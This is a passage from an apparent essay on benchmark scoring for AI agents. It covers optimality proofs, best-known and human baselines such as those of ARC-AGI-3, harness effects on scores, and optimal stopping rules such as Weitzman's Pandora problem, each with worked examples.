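Even a tester who has the optimal solution may be unable to show that it is optimal. Cushing, Benton and Kambhampati (2011), in *Cost Based Satisficing Search Considered Harmful*, divide a search into discovery, which finds the solution, and proof, which rules out any solution with a lower cost. They imagine a problem whose two best plans have 10 actions and 1,000 actions. Either plan could have the lower total cost, because each action in the long plan may cost very little. Finding the short plan takes time exponential in at most 10, but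 proving that it costs less than the long plan takes time exponential in at least 1,000, because in general the search must find both plans to compare them.

Uneven action costs cause this gap. In a version of the supplier task, an agent could pay $5 to ask an industry analyst, who knows all the price rises, or read web pages at 1 cent each. Asking the analyst solves the task in one step. To prove that asking is cheapest, a tester would have to rule out every sequence of up to 499 page reads. If each page offers ten links, there are 10<sup>499</sup> sequences of exactly 499 reads. If a page cost $1 instead, the tester would need to check only the roughly 11,000 sequences of up to four reads.

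Cushing and colleagues express this with ε, the cost of the cheapest action divided by the cost of the most expensive one. If each position offers b actions and the optimal solution has d steps, a search guided by cost can take time proportional to b<sup>d/ε</sup>. In the supplier example ε is 0.002, so the exponent for a one-step solution is 500.

Uneven costs can also make a search slower to find good solutions. Another of their examples is a counter that wraps round, like a car's odometer. With ten binary digits, it runs from 0 to 1,023. The task is to get from 0 to 1,022 by adding or subtracting 1. Each step costs 1, except that wrapping round costs 512. Subtracting twice costs 513 and adding 1,022 times costs 1,022, so subtracting is better. But a search that always extends the lowest-cost partial plan tries hundreds of additions before it continues from the first subtraction. A search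 that prefers plans with few steps finds the better solution almost at once, although it still needs a long time to prove that the solution is optimal.

Cushing and colleagues therefore advise searching by number of steps when a good solution is needed quickly, even if cost matters. In tests with two planners, LAMA and SapaReplan, this worked better than searching by cost. The best version still considered cost to some extent, by estimating how many steps remained on the lowest-cost route to the goal.

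Realistic action costs therefore make it harder to prove that a solution is optimal. Assigning the same cost to a page read and a consultation would make the proof easier, but the score would then be a poor measure of what the agent cost. It seems better to keep the realistic costs and compare agents with a reference that may not be optimal.

### The best solution anyone has found

In the 2008 planning competition, ICAPS's *Evaluation schema* gave each plan from a satisficing planner a score of Q*/Q, where Q was the plan's cost and Q* was the cost of the optimal plan. A plan with a cost of 50 scored 0.8 if the optimal cost was 40. The planner with the highest total score won. The organisers tried to find the optimal plans with problem-specific solvers. Where they couldn't, they set Q* to the cost of the best plan that they or any competitor had found.

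A best-known reference changes whenever somebody finds a cheaper solution. Run A, with a cost of 10, is the cheapest full success among the six supplier runs. If someone then finds a full success with a cost of 5, the scores at λ = 1 change as follows:

| Run | Ratio score, before | Ratio score, after | Regret, before | Regret, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A: full success, cost 10 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 5 |
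| B: full success, cost 25 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 15 | 20 |
| C: full success, cost 70 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 60 | 65 |
| D: partial answer, cost 4 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 34 | 39 |
| E: failure, cost 30 | 0 | 0 | 120 | 125 |
| F: no action | 0 | 0 | 90 | 95 |

A's ratio score and its lead over B both halve. Under subtraction, every regret goes up by 5, so the gaps between the runs stay the same.

On a single task, a new reference multiplies the ratio scores of all full successes by the same factor, so their order can't change. Across several tasks the order can change, because the factor differs from task to task. *The deterministic part of the seventh International Planning Competition* (Linares López, Jiménez Celorrio and García Olaya) discusses this problem in the 2011 competition, which kept the ratio but built no optimal solver for any type of problem, so every score depended on the best plan that an entrant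 found.

In their example, planner A solves two tasks at costs of 100 and 110, and planner B solves them at 120 and 100. The best known cost is 100 for both tasks, so A wins. If the true optima are 20 and 50, B should have won:

| Planner | Cost, task 1 | Cost, task 2 | Score against best known | Score against true optima | Score after planner C enters |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 100 | 110 | 1.91 | 0.65 | 1.11 |
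| B | 120 | 100 | 1.83 | 0.67 | 1.17 |
| C | 20 | Unsolved | – | – | 1.00 |

The last column adds a third planner to the example. C solves the first task at a cost of 20 and fails the second. C comes last, but its plan lowers the other planners' scores on the first task. A had its advantage on that task, so B overtakes A. Linares López and colleagues point out that a research team might keep a planner out of the competition because it could hurt another of the team's entries.

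The scores against the best known plans also look too good. A's score of 1.91 out of 2 suggests that A is almost perfect, but its first plan costs five times the optimum.

The competition's real results showed a similar effect. It had one track for planners that used a single processor and another for planners that used several, with the same problems in both. LAMA-2011 won the first track with 216.33 points, and ArvandHerd won the second with 227.07. When Linares López and colleagues rescored the same plans as one competition, LAMA dropped slightly to 215.51, but ArvandHerd dropped to 210.41 and fell behind. ArvandHerd's first score was high partly because the seven other planners in its track had set a weaker standard.

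Subtraction avoids these reversals. Planner A's two plans cost 210 in total and planner B's cost 220, so if both planners earn the same rewards, A scores higher than B regardless of what solutions others find. Benchmark designers who prefer a ratio because their tasks differ greatly in size can reduce the problem by searching hard for good reference solutions before the test. The 2008 organisers did this with special solvers and sometimes used solutions made by people. Designers should also publish the cost of every run so that anyone can recalculate the scores when a better solution is found.

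### Reference routes and model answers

A designer can also prepare the reference without waiting for competitors. *Mine Odyssey* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in Minecraft copies of 30 real places. In each of its 180 tasks, the agent must visit between 2 and 12 stops in a given order. The benchmark measures efficiency with SPL, but uses the length of a reference path through the stops instead of a proven shortest path. The team used a pathfinding program to check that the stops were reachable, then walked the routes in the game. These checks show that each task has a solution, but a route shorter than the reference may exist.

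A computed route is only as accurate as the map used to compute it. If the map leaves out a doorway, the reference route will be too long, and an agent that walks through the doorway will score no better than one that follows the reference, since SPL is capped at 1. If the map shows a gap where there is really a wall, the reference will be too short and no agent can score 1.

GPT-6 Astra completed 85.6% of the tasks with an SPL of 53.7%, and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 73.9% with an SPL of 50.4%. Dividing SPL by the completion rate gives about 0.63 for Astra and 0.68 for Opus, so Opus's routes were closer to the reference length when it succeeded, perhaps because it failed more of the awkward tasks. If every reference route were 10% longer than necessary, both ratios would be up to 10% too high. Opus would probably still have the higher ratio, but we couldn't tell exactly how much further than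 necessary either agent had travelled.

Some benchmarks go further and require the agent's actions to match a model answer, as MCPAgentBench does for agents that call tools. This fails other solutions that are just as good. Suppose the model answer to the supplier task uses five database searches, which the agent can do in any order. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders, all with the same result and cost, and a grader that requires the model answer's order rejects 119 of them. If each search can be done with either of two equivalent tools, there are 120 × 2<sup>5</sup> = 3,840 equally good solutions. The grader would also reject a better solution that uses only four searches.

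The model answer is still useful for its action cost. A benchmark can accept any run that produces the right result and compare that run's action cost with the model answer's. When action costs are subtracted from rewards, an agent that finds the solution with four searches would have negative regret, a sign that the designer should update the reference.

### People as the reference

ARC-AGI-3 compares agents with people. Its 135 games have no instructions, so players must work out the controls and the goal themselves. Each game has at least six levels, which players must complete in order.

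One reason to compare agents with people is that the optimum would be an unfair standard. A player who already knows the rules can win a level in very few moves, but a first-time player needs some moves to discover them. The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* therefore keeps three figures for each level. The first is an estimate of the fewest moves possible for a player who already understands the game. The second is the fewest moves that any person used on a first attempt. The difference between them shows roughly how many moves even a good player needs for learning. The third is the human baseline, which reflects more ordinary play and is used in the score.

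An action is a turn in which the player affects the game. Reasoning, tool calls and retries inside the model don't count. The foundation chose this measure partly because, unlike token counts, it applies equally to people and machines.

The foundation set the baselines by testing members of the public in San Francisco. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives 458 participants, while the technical report gives 486. At least ten people tried each game in the final set. Participants had one attempt at each game they saw, and earned about $130 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they completed.

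For each level, the baseline h is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If the number of people is even, the higher of the two middle values counts, so with four people it is the third-best result. An agent that completes the level in a actions scores

S = (h / a)²

with a cap of 1.15. For a baseline of 10 actions, this gives:

| Agent's actions | Level score |
|---:|---:|
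| 5 | 1.15 (4.00 without the cap) |
| 10 | 1.00 |
| 11 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.01 |

The foundation squares the ratio because it considers 50% too generous for an agent that needs twice as many actions as a person. Squaring roughly doubles the penalty for the first extra action, from 9 points out of 100 to 17. The foundation's example of a 0.01 score for 100 actions can't occur in an official test, which stops an agent at five times the baseline to save money. The technical report calls the effect of this limit negligible, which is true for the level where the agent is stopped, since a slower finish would have earned less than 4%. But an agent stopped on level 3 also can't try level 4, where it might have done better.

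A game's score is an average of its level scores, with each level weighted by its number. The first levels count least because they are tutorials that an agent can sometimes win by luck. In a game with five levels, the weights add up to 15, and the last level is worth a third of the total. The game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. An agent that completes only the first four of five levels gets at most 10/15 = 66.7%, however few actions it used. The final score is the average over all games.

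Scoring each level separately keeps the long levels from dominating the total score. In one game, level 6 takes about 50 actions and level 1 takes fewer than five, so if the benchmark added up the actions across levels, a small inefficiency on level 6 would hide a large one on level 1.

### Why the baseline and the cap changed

At first, the baseline was the second-best person's result on each level, and no level score could exceed 100%. ARC Prize changed both rules in 2026, after players and developers had submitted nearly a million results on the public games.

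The baseline was changed to reduce the effect of luck. On at least one level, players had to make an early choice without enough information, and a wrong guess could make it impossible to finish in the minimum number of actions. Anyone who guessed wrong was then bound to do worse than a second-best player who had guessed right. The median depends less on a few lucky runs.

The change can greatly affect an agent's score on a single level. If five people complete a level in 18, 20, 26, 30 and 41 actions, the old baseline is 20 and the new one is 26. An agent that uses 26 actions would have scored (20/26)² = 0.59 under the old rule and scores 1 under the new one.

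The cap changed because a player could beat the baseline by a wide margin on almost every level and still miss 100% after one poor level. In a five-level game, an agent might beat the baseline by a wide margin on the first four levels and score 0.9 on the fifth. Under the old cap of 1, its weighted average was (10 × 1 + 5 × 0.9) / 15 = 96.7%. With a cap of 1.15, it is (10 × 1.15 + 5 × 0.9) / 15 = 106.7%, which is reduced to 100%, the maximum game score.

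The formula printed in the technical report doesn't quite match this description. It applies the cap of 1.15 before squaring, which allows a level score of up to 1.32, while the report's text and ARC Prize's published scoring rules limit the level score to 1.15. Under the published rules, an agent with the maximum score on the first four levels could use about 20% more actions than the baseline on the fifth and still get 100%, compared with about 68% more under the printed formula.

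ARC Prize reports that the two changes together raised the scores of people and AI systems by only about half a percentage point. Even so, the changes show how much the score depends on the designers' choices. The second-best player and the median player are both reasonable references, and an agent can do worse than the second-best player but better than the median.

### What the human baseline leaves out

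When the foundation says people can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two people completed each one, not that a typical person can solve them all. In ARC Prize's figures for the 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) completed every level. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of the 14 who tried another did.

The baseline counts only people who completed the level, so on hard levels it can come from a small and unusually able group. But the payment scheme probably made the baseline easier to match, since participants earned $5 for finishing a game, however many actions they used. People and models also received the same prompt, which told them to win without mentioning efficiency. Both might have played more carefully if they had known that every action counted. The comparison is fair in that respect, but the baseline measures how people play when they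 simply want to finish.

Critics of the benchmark object that its score hides how much of a game an agent completed, and the scoring rules support this objection. An agent that completes only the first of five levels, at the human baseline, scores 1/15 = 6.7%. An agent that wins the game by completing all five levels, but takes four times as many actions as the baseline, scores lower, at (1/4)² = 6.25%.

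When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. An agent can complete levels and still score this low, though many readers took the result to mean that the models could do almost nothing. Under the current rules, an agent that completed the first level of every six-level game with five times as many actions as the baseline would score only 0.2%. The foundation can reasonably reply that it set out to measure how efficiently an agent learns, and that blind trial and error should earn little. The simplest solution is to report the share of levels completed next to the score.

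The critics also object that the caps hide performance above the human level. Results from GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, have since shown that this is a practical problem. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7%* (Buntz, 2026) reports that in one set of runs the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels it completed, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. A level completed with 51.7% fewer actions than the baseline would score about 4.3 without the cap. With the cap it scores 1.15, the same as a level completed with 10% fewer.

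The caps keep one level from dominating a game's score. Without them, an agent that found a bug and finished a 20-action level in 2 actions would score 100 on that level. Subtraction limits this distortion without a cap, because saving 18 actions adds only 18 times the charge per action to the score.

### Scores since the launch

The figures below 1% went out of date within months. ARC Prize's *Results* for late November 2026 list GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Some models are still far behind, such as Grok 4.7 at 10.05%.

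The top scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and determines what it remembers between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with two of them. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. The table gives the score and the total cost of each test:

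| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---:|---:|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when reasoning was switched off. A model that loses track of what it has learned probably has to repeat some experiments, and each repeated move lowers its score. ARC-AGI-3 therefore measures the model and its harness together.

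This can easily make comparisons between models misleading. Constantin notes that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) had already described how retained reasoning and condensed conversations improved GPT-5.6's results.

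The order of the leading models depends on the harness too. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 81.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3% with the Standard harness, whereas ARC Prize's list ranks GPT-6.2 Astra higher.

When the benchmark began, the foundation barred special harnesses from its official leaderboard because a harness designed for particular games could contain much of the solution. In one game, a harness built at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1%. In another, the same model scored 0% with and without it. The Provider Adapter is more general, so its results are better evidence of what a user would get from the model. The Standard harness is still useful for comparing models under the same conditions.

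Astra's results also show that taking fewer actions can lower the bill. With the Standard harness, the test at maximum effort cost little more than half as much as the one at medium effort. ARC Prize attributes this to the model solving the games in fewer actions, which required fewer calls and tokens. Costs don't always fall, however. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) changed one instruction to encourage an agent to stop and report difficulties; a simple program then told it to continue. The agent's average ARC-AGI-3 score rose by 1.4 to 7.3 percentage points across four combinations of model and reasoning effort, but its token costs also rose. Whether that was an improvement depends on the cost of an action relative to the cost of a token.

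### Claims that don't need the optimum

Net scores rank the runs and show the gaps between them without any reference, and a tester can often bound the optimum too. The best known solution gives a lower bound, because the optimal net score can't be lower than one already achieved. For an upper bound, the tester needs a cost that no solution can go below. Planning researchers get such figures from admissible estimates, which never exceed the true remaining cost. In a navigation task, the straight-line distance between the stops is one such estimate, since no route can be shorter.

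In the supplier task, every full answer might need at least one database search, which costs 2 units, and a final report, which costs 1. No full success can then cost less than 3, and no partial answer can earn more than 60 points, so at λ = 1 the optimal net score is between 90 and 97. A's true regret is between 0 and 7 and C's is between 60 and 67, so the tester knows that C isn't optimal but can't tell whether A is. If someone finds the solution that costs 5, the range for the optimal score narrows to 95–97.

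The limits on A's ratio score are much wider, from 0.3 to 1, because a small uncertainty about the reference cost is proportionally large when that cost is small.

Limits on the reference costs can sometimes settle a ranking even when scores are ratios. In the planning competition example, A stays ahead of B as long as the reference cost of the first task is more than 6/11, or about 55%, of the reference cost of the second. The second reference cost can't be more than 100, since B found a plan at that cost. If the organisers could prove that no plan for the first task costs less than 55, they could declare A the winner without knowing either optimum.

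The remaining kind of claim is a gap to a named reference. The reference can be a person, an earlier agent or a target that the designer picked. Rodionov, for example, uses a target for a set of maze puzzles that requires the agent to use fewer actions than a chosen fraction of a fixed budget. Such a claim is only as informative as its description of the reference. A reader can't tell from "98.6% on ARC-AGI-3" what 100% means or which harness the model had. "51.7% fewer actions per level than the median first-time player who completed the level, with the Provider Adapter" is longer, but it will still be true if someone finds a better way to play.

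## When looking for a better solution costs more than it saves

So far the net score has charged agents only for what they do. Agents also spend money and time on deciding what to do, for example by comparing plans before they start. If d is this deliberation cost, in the same unit as the action costs, the net score becomes

U = R − λ·(Σc(a) + d)

Suppose an agent has worked out a plan for the supplier task that would lead to run B, a full success with an action cost of 25. It hasn't started yet, and there may be a cheaper plan. Run A costs only 10, so at λ = 1 the agent would gain 15 points by finding A's plan. If a further search finds that plan with probability 0.4, the search is worth 0.4 × 15 = 6 points on average, and the agent shouldn't pay more than 6 units for it. The table shows what happens if the search costs 10:

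| What the agent does | Action cost | Cost of the search | Net score without deliberation | Net score with deliberation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Uses plan B at once | 25 | 0 | 75 | 75 |
| Searches and finds plan A | 10 | 10 | 90 | 80 |
| Searches, finds nothing, uses plan B | 25 | 10 | 75 | 65 |

Searching averages 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 65 = 71, so the agent does better by using B immediately, even though B doesn't have the lowest action cost. If a benchmark doesn't subtract the cost of deliberation, searching averages 81 and looks better. Such benchmarks, including ARC-AGI-3, therefore reward agents for thinking as long as the rules allow.

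The limit of 6 units doesn't depend on λ, because A and B differ only in cost. It would depend on λ if the agent had D's plan, which gives the partial answer. Moving from D to A gains 34 points at λ = 1, so a 40% chance of finding A is worth up to 13.6 units of search. At λ = 5 the move gains only 10 points, and the same chance is worth up to 0.8 units.

Deliberation and action can be hard to separate in language-model agents, since a web search is an action that often helps the agent choose its next one. The total is the same whether a search is classed as deliberation or action, as long as the benchmark counts its cost only once.

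### The cost of proving that a solution is optimal

Hansson and Mayer (2013), in *The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions*, argue that an agent that cares about its resources can never guarantee an optimal solution. (They wrote the paper around 1988; 2013 is the date of the online copy.) The argument goes as follows:

1. The quality of a solution includes what it cost to find.
2. To guarantee that a solution is optimal, an agent must verify that no better one exists.
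3. Verification uses resources.
4. A verified solution is therefore worse than the same solution without the verification, so it isn't optimal.

To support the claim about quality, they describe a general who needs a battle plan. One colonel can produce a brilliant, safe plan in three days, and another can produce a riskier one in under three hours. If both plans were finished, the general would almost certainly pick the first. But neither exists yet, so the general has to choose between the colonels, and may have to choose the faster colonel if time is short.

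This is convincing when a longer search is worse for the user, which isn't always the case. Hansson and Mayer dismiss a problem-solver who is indifferent to computing time, arguing that an algorithm that never finished would satisfy such a person. That seems hasty, because someone may not care whether a computer works for one hour or ten overnight and still want an answer by morning.

The claims about verification rest on a short proof. Hansson and Mayer measure effort by the number of states an algorithm generates while it searches. To find the best path, it must generate the states on that path. If it generates any others, finding the same path with less effort would have been a better solution, so it must generate only the states on the path. But then it has searched nowhere else and can't rule out a shorter path.

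Hansson and Mayer accept that an agent with prior knowledge could guarantee that its solution is optimal. For instance, a robot's route must be the shortest if it is exactly as long as the straight line to the goal. They also show that verification can be impossible as well as wasteful. A robot that delivers mail in an eight-hour day will not have time to verify its route if the building is large enough, because the work grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Many tasks, however, are small enough to check.

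The conclusion follows, but it's weaker than it sounds, because it compares the verified solution with one that an agent found by luck without searching further. If verifying that A is optimal costs 2 units, A's net score drops from 90 to 88, still well above B's 75. So an agent that verifies its solution can fall short of a perfect score and still do much better than one that settled for B. Whether the good-enough solution scores higher depends on the rewards and action costs, as it did in the table above.

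One reply to the whole argument is that many tasks recur, so an agent can spread the cost of a search over them. If the company wants the same price report every month, the 10-unit search saves more than it costs by the second month, when the average total saving reaches 2 × 6 = 12 units. Proving that a plan is the best can also be worthwhile, since nobody will need to look for a better one later. The paradox still formally holds, because an agent that guessed the best plan and never checked would have spent less. But if a proof costs 50 units and the company uses the plan 1,000 times, the difference is 0.05 units per use. The reply works only if the task stays the same, and Hansson and Mayer note that unexpected changes can make a precomputed plan useless. In this example, that could happen if a supplier redesigned its website.

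Their own proposal is to choose an algorithm by its expected value to the user, as with any uncertain prospect. In their example, one algorithm takes 35 minutes to find a solution that costs $7,500 to carry out, and another takes two weeks to find one that costs $1,250. The slow algorithm is better if the delay costs less than $6,250, or about $447 a day.

They tested the idea on the Eight Puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a 3 × 3 board. Their algorithm looks a fixed number of moves ahead before each move, and a separate program predicts how far ahead it should look to suit a given user. The user in the experiment considered a 20-move solution found in 8 minutes about as good as a 93-move solution found in 4 minutes. On 1,000 puzzles at each level of difficulty, the predicted setting was the best one 88.3% of the time. In the worst cases it was three settings off,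 but the user still lost less than 0.1% in value. So it's possible to predict quite accurately how much thinking is worthwhile, at least for a puzzle whose statistics are known, but an agent on an unfamiliar website has much less information to base a prediction on.

### What one more step of thinking is worth

Hansson and Mayer also suggested that an algorithm should search until the expected value of searching further falls below that of committing to a move. Around 1990, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this idea into a general theory. They treated each computation as an action with a value of its own:

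value of computation = expected value of the action chosen afterwards − value of the best action now − cost of the computation

For the agent that holds plan B, the best action now is worth 75, and searching first raises the expected value to 75 + 6 = 81 before subtracting the cost of the search. The search therefore has a net value of 2 if it costs 4 and −4 if it costs 10.

A computation is worth nothing if it can't change what the agent does. An agent that has already found A's plan, and will use it with or without a proof that it is optimal, gains nothing from the proof. The only reason to attempt one is that the attempt might turn up a better plan.

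An agent can keep the calculation manageable by judging each computation as if it had to act immediately afterwards. This can make it stop too soon. Suppose the search for A's plan has two stages that cost 2 units each, and the agent learns nothing useful until it has finished both. The agent stops because the first stage alone costs 2 and gains nothing, even though both stages together cost 4 and gain 6 on average.

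Deciding whether a computation is worthwhile also takes effort, and so does deciding whether to make that decision. Bounded optimality, which Russell developed further with Devika Subramanian in the 1990s, avoids this regress by judging the agent's program instead of its individual acts. A program is bounded optimal if no other program that can run on the same machine has a higher expected score over the tasks it will face. The designer can compare programs beforehand, so the agent doesn't have to prove anything while it works.

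In the supplier example, suppose that a cheaper plan exists on 40% of tasks, and that a search costing 10 always finds it if it exists. Suppose also that a quick check costing 1 shows whether there is anything to find. Three programs would then score as follows:

| Program | Cheaper plan exists (40%) | No cheaper plan (60%) | Average net score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Always uses plan B | 75 | 75 | 75 |
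| Always searches | 80 | 65 | 71 |
| Checks, then searches only if there is something to find | 79 | 74 | 76 |

On each task, the program that checks scores one point less than another program that happened to do the right thing without checking. But the program that checks has the highest average score, which is what matters to a user who can't tell the tasks apart in advance.

A benchmark that subtracts a penalty for deliberation and averages scores over many tasks compares programs in this way. It can show which tested program is best, but not that any of them is bounded optimal, because an untested program might do better. The program that does best on the benchmark may also be far from the best for a user's own tasks.

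### Which option to check, and when to stop

One class of problems has an exact rule for when to stop searching. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) imagines that Pandora has several closed boxes, each with an unknown reward. She knows the possible rewards in each box, their probabilities and the cost of opening it. She can open as many boxes as she likes, one at a time, but may keep only the best reward she finds.

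Weitzman gives each box a reservation price z, the reward in hand that would make her indifferent between opening that box and stopping. If x is the reward in the box, c is the cost of opening it and there is no delay, then z solves

c = E[max(x − z, 0)]

The right-hand side is the average amount by which the box's reward exceeds z. Pandora should open the closed box with the highest reservation price, and stop once the best reward she has found exceeds the reservation price of every closed box. Each reservation price depends only on its own box, so she can calculate them one at a time without working through every possible order of opening the boxes.

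If a box contains a reward R with probability p and otherwise nothing, the formula becomes

z = R − c/p

The search for A's plan is such a box, with R = 90 and p = 0.4. The agent already holds a plan worth 75. If the search costs 4, its reservation price is 90 − 4/0.4 = 80, which is above 75, so the agent should search. If it costs 10, the reservation price is 65, so the agent should stop. The reservation price equals 75 when the search costs 6, the same cost limit as before.

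When several searches could find the same thing, the agent should first try the one with the highest probability of success per unit of cost. Suppose asking a colleague costs 4 units and has a 40% chance of success, while looking through an old report costs 1 unit and has an 8% chance. The agent should ask the colleague first, because 0.4/4 is more than 0.08/1. If the colleague doesn't know, the report is still worth checking, since its reservation price is 90 − 1/0.08 = 77.5.

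The best order can be surprising. In Weitzman's main example, a company wants a cheaper way to make a product and can develop two technologies:

| | Alpha | Omega |
|---|---:|---:|
| Development cost | 15 | 20 |
| Development time | 1 period | 2 periods |
| Possible savings | 100 or 55, equally likely | 240 with probability 0.2, otherwise 0 |
| Value if developed alone, at 10% interest per period | 55.5 | 19.7 |
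| Reservation price | 55.8 | 58.0 |

The company should start with omega, even though alpha is cheaper, quicker, less risky and worth far more on average. Starting with omega has an expected value of 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha. If omega succeeds, the company can skip alpha. If the company starts with alpha and saves only 55, it will want to try omega anyway. An agent that tries a long shot first may therefore be searching well, even though the first step will look like a waste in most runs.

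Weitzman warns that the rule doesn't generalise easily. It assumes, among other things, that the boxes are independent, so opening one reveals nothing about the others. But agents often learn about other options by checking one. For example, if one supplier's website has no old prices, the others may well have none either.

The rule also assumes that Pandora can't take a box without opening it, whereas an agent can usually submit an answer it hasn't checked. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, shows that this option can change the best order for opening boxes. In one of her examples, a student has offers from two schools and can visit either for a cost of 0.25. School A is worth 1, 2 or 5, with probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. School B is worth 0 or 3, with equal probability. The reservation prices are 4 and 2.5, so under Weitzman's rule the student visits A first.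 But a student who may accept an offer unseen should visit B first. If B is worth 0, the student takes A without a visit and saves the cost. Visiting B first is worth 2.625 on average, compared with 2.56 for visiting A first. Doval finds conditions under which the best policy is still simple, but in general the order can depend on what the student has learned so far.

### How programmers chose a stopping rule

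In *Modeling Agents through Bounded Rationality Theories* (Rosenfeld and Kraus, 2009), 41 computer science students wrote agents for a search problem with a known solution. The agent has to buy a television. Prices are normally distributed with mean 1,000 and standard deviation 200, and each store visit costs 15. The agent can go back to any store it has visited. Its score is the price it pays plus the cost of its visits, so lower is better.

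All the stores are alike, so they all have the same reservation price, 789. The agent should buy as soon as it has seen a price of 789 or less, because one more visit would then save less than 15 on average.

None of the students used the best cut-off, 789, though several used similar ones such as 800. If the number of stores is unlimited, a cut-off of 800 raises the average total cost by only about 0.4, while 900 raises it by about 31 and 700 by about 48. A programmer who picks a sensible round number can therefore get nearly all the benefit of the exact solution without solving the equation.

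Most students lost more than that because they used the wrong kind of rule. About 73% of the agents bought at once if the price was below some cut-off, but stopped after a fixed number of stores and took the cheapest price so far. The limit on stores can only hurt. If the lowest price an agent has seen is 850, one more visit will save about 26 on average and cost 15, whether it's the third visit or the twentieth.

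Rosenfeld and Kraus ran each agent 50 times. The optimal agent's average cost was 789.2, the best student agent's was 790.1, and the average across student agents was about 830. Of the 41 students, 14 had instructions to get the best possible result, and the other 27 had to build agents that shopped the way they would. The two groups averaged 828 and 835, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

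The students had good reason to try, because the agent's performance counted for about 20% of the course grade, according to the longer version of the study, *Modeling Agents Based on Aspiration Adaptation Theory* (2012). It also reports on 53 other people who only had to describe a strategy in words. None of them gave the optimal strategy either, and about half combined a cut-off price with a limit on the number of stores, so programming difficulties don't explain the result.

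Giving up after a few stores resembles what Simon expected of a satisficer, whose aspiration level falls when good options are scarce. It's a mistake here only because the agent knows the distribution of prices, so it learns nothing new from a run of expensive stores. An agent that doesn't know what is possible should lower its aspiration level after repeated failures. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) simulated an agent that repeatedly chooses between options with unknown success rates and tries to reach a target rate. When no option could reach the target, the agent never settled on one. Adjusting the target based on the results reduced the agent's regret.

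### Giving a language model the probabilities

An agent needs some idea of the probabilities to follow a good stopping rule. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) tested whether Qwen3-8B, a small language model, makes better decisions on three tasks when it is given these probabilities explicitly. A correct answer earns 1 point, multiplied by a discount factor for each check the model makes before answering.

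In the simplest task, exactly one of several boxes contains a prize. The model can verify a box, which multiplies the eventual reward by γ, or commit to one and end the game. Let q be the probability that the likeliest box has the prize, and V(S) the value of playing on with the set of boxes S. The best policy follows from

V(S) = max{ q, γ·(q + (1 − q)·V(S without the likeliest box)) }

The first term is the value of committing now. The second is the value of verifying the box most likely to hold the prize, where the model either finds the prize or continues with one fewer box. When only one box is left, V is 1.

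With two boxes, a single check always reveals where the prize is, so verifying is worth γ and the model should commit if q is greater than γ. Ding and colleagues state this as the general rule in their main text, but it can fail with three boxes. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 and γ = 0.55, committing is worth 0.5. Verifying the likeliest box is worth only 0.55 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.55) = 0.43, because the model may need a second check. The model should therefore commit, although 0.5 is less than 0.55. The recursion in the paper's appendix gives the correct choice.

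In the second task, the model answers factual questions from the PopQA data set and may look up a document first. It should do so if

γ × (chance of being right with the document) ≥ chance of being right without it

With documents, the model answers correctly a little under 60% of the time. At γ = 0.5, looking something up is therefore worth about 0.29, so the model should answer from memory if that has more than a 29% chance of being correct. But the model's estimates of its own accuracy are poor. Ding and colleagues asked it for its confidence and corrected those estimates with a formula fitted to other questions, which cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.618 to 0.029.

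The third task is to answer a question about a data file whose format is unknown. The model has to get three things right: the character that separates the columns, the quotation mark, and whether to skip the first row. It can run a test that reveals one of these, or run its code on a guess and see whether it works. The file's name contains hints, which a small separate program turns into probabilities. The option it rates most likely is right about 67% of the time.

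The best choice depends on the relative prices of tests and code. If the three guesses are independent, all of them are right with probability 0.67³ = 0.30. Suppose each test multiplies the reward by 0.8, and that a model whose first guess fails then runs all three tests and tries again:

| Price of running code | Test everything first | Run code on a guess first |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same as one test | 0.41 | 0.47 |
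| Same as four tests | 0.21 | 0.18 |

Ding and colleagues compared the model's average reward with and without the explicit probabilities. For the files, they also trained versions of the model by reinforcement learning, using the discounted reward as the goal:

| Task | Without probabilities | With probabilities |
|---|---:|---:|
| Boxes | 0.476 | 0.625 |
| Questions | 0.283 | 0.293 |
| Files, no training | 0.229 | 0.240 |
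| Files, after training | 0.259 | 0.268 |

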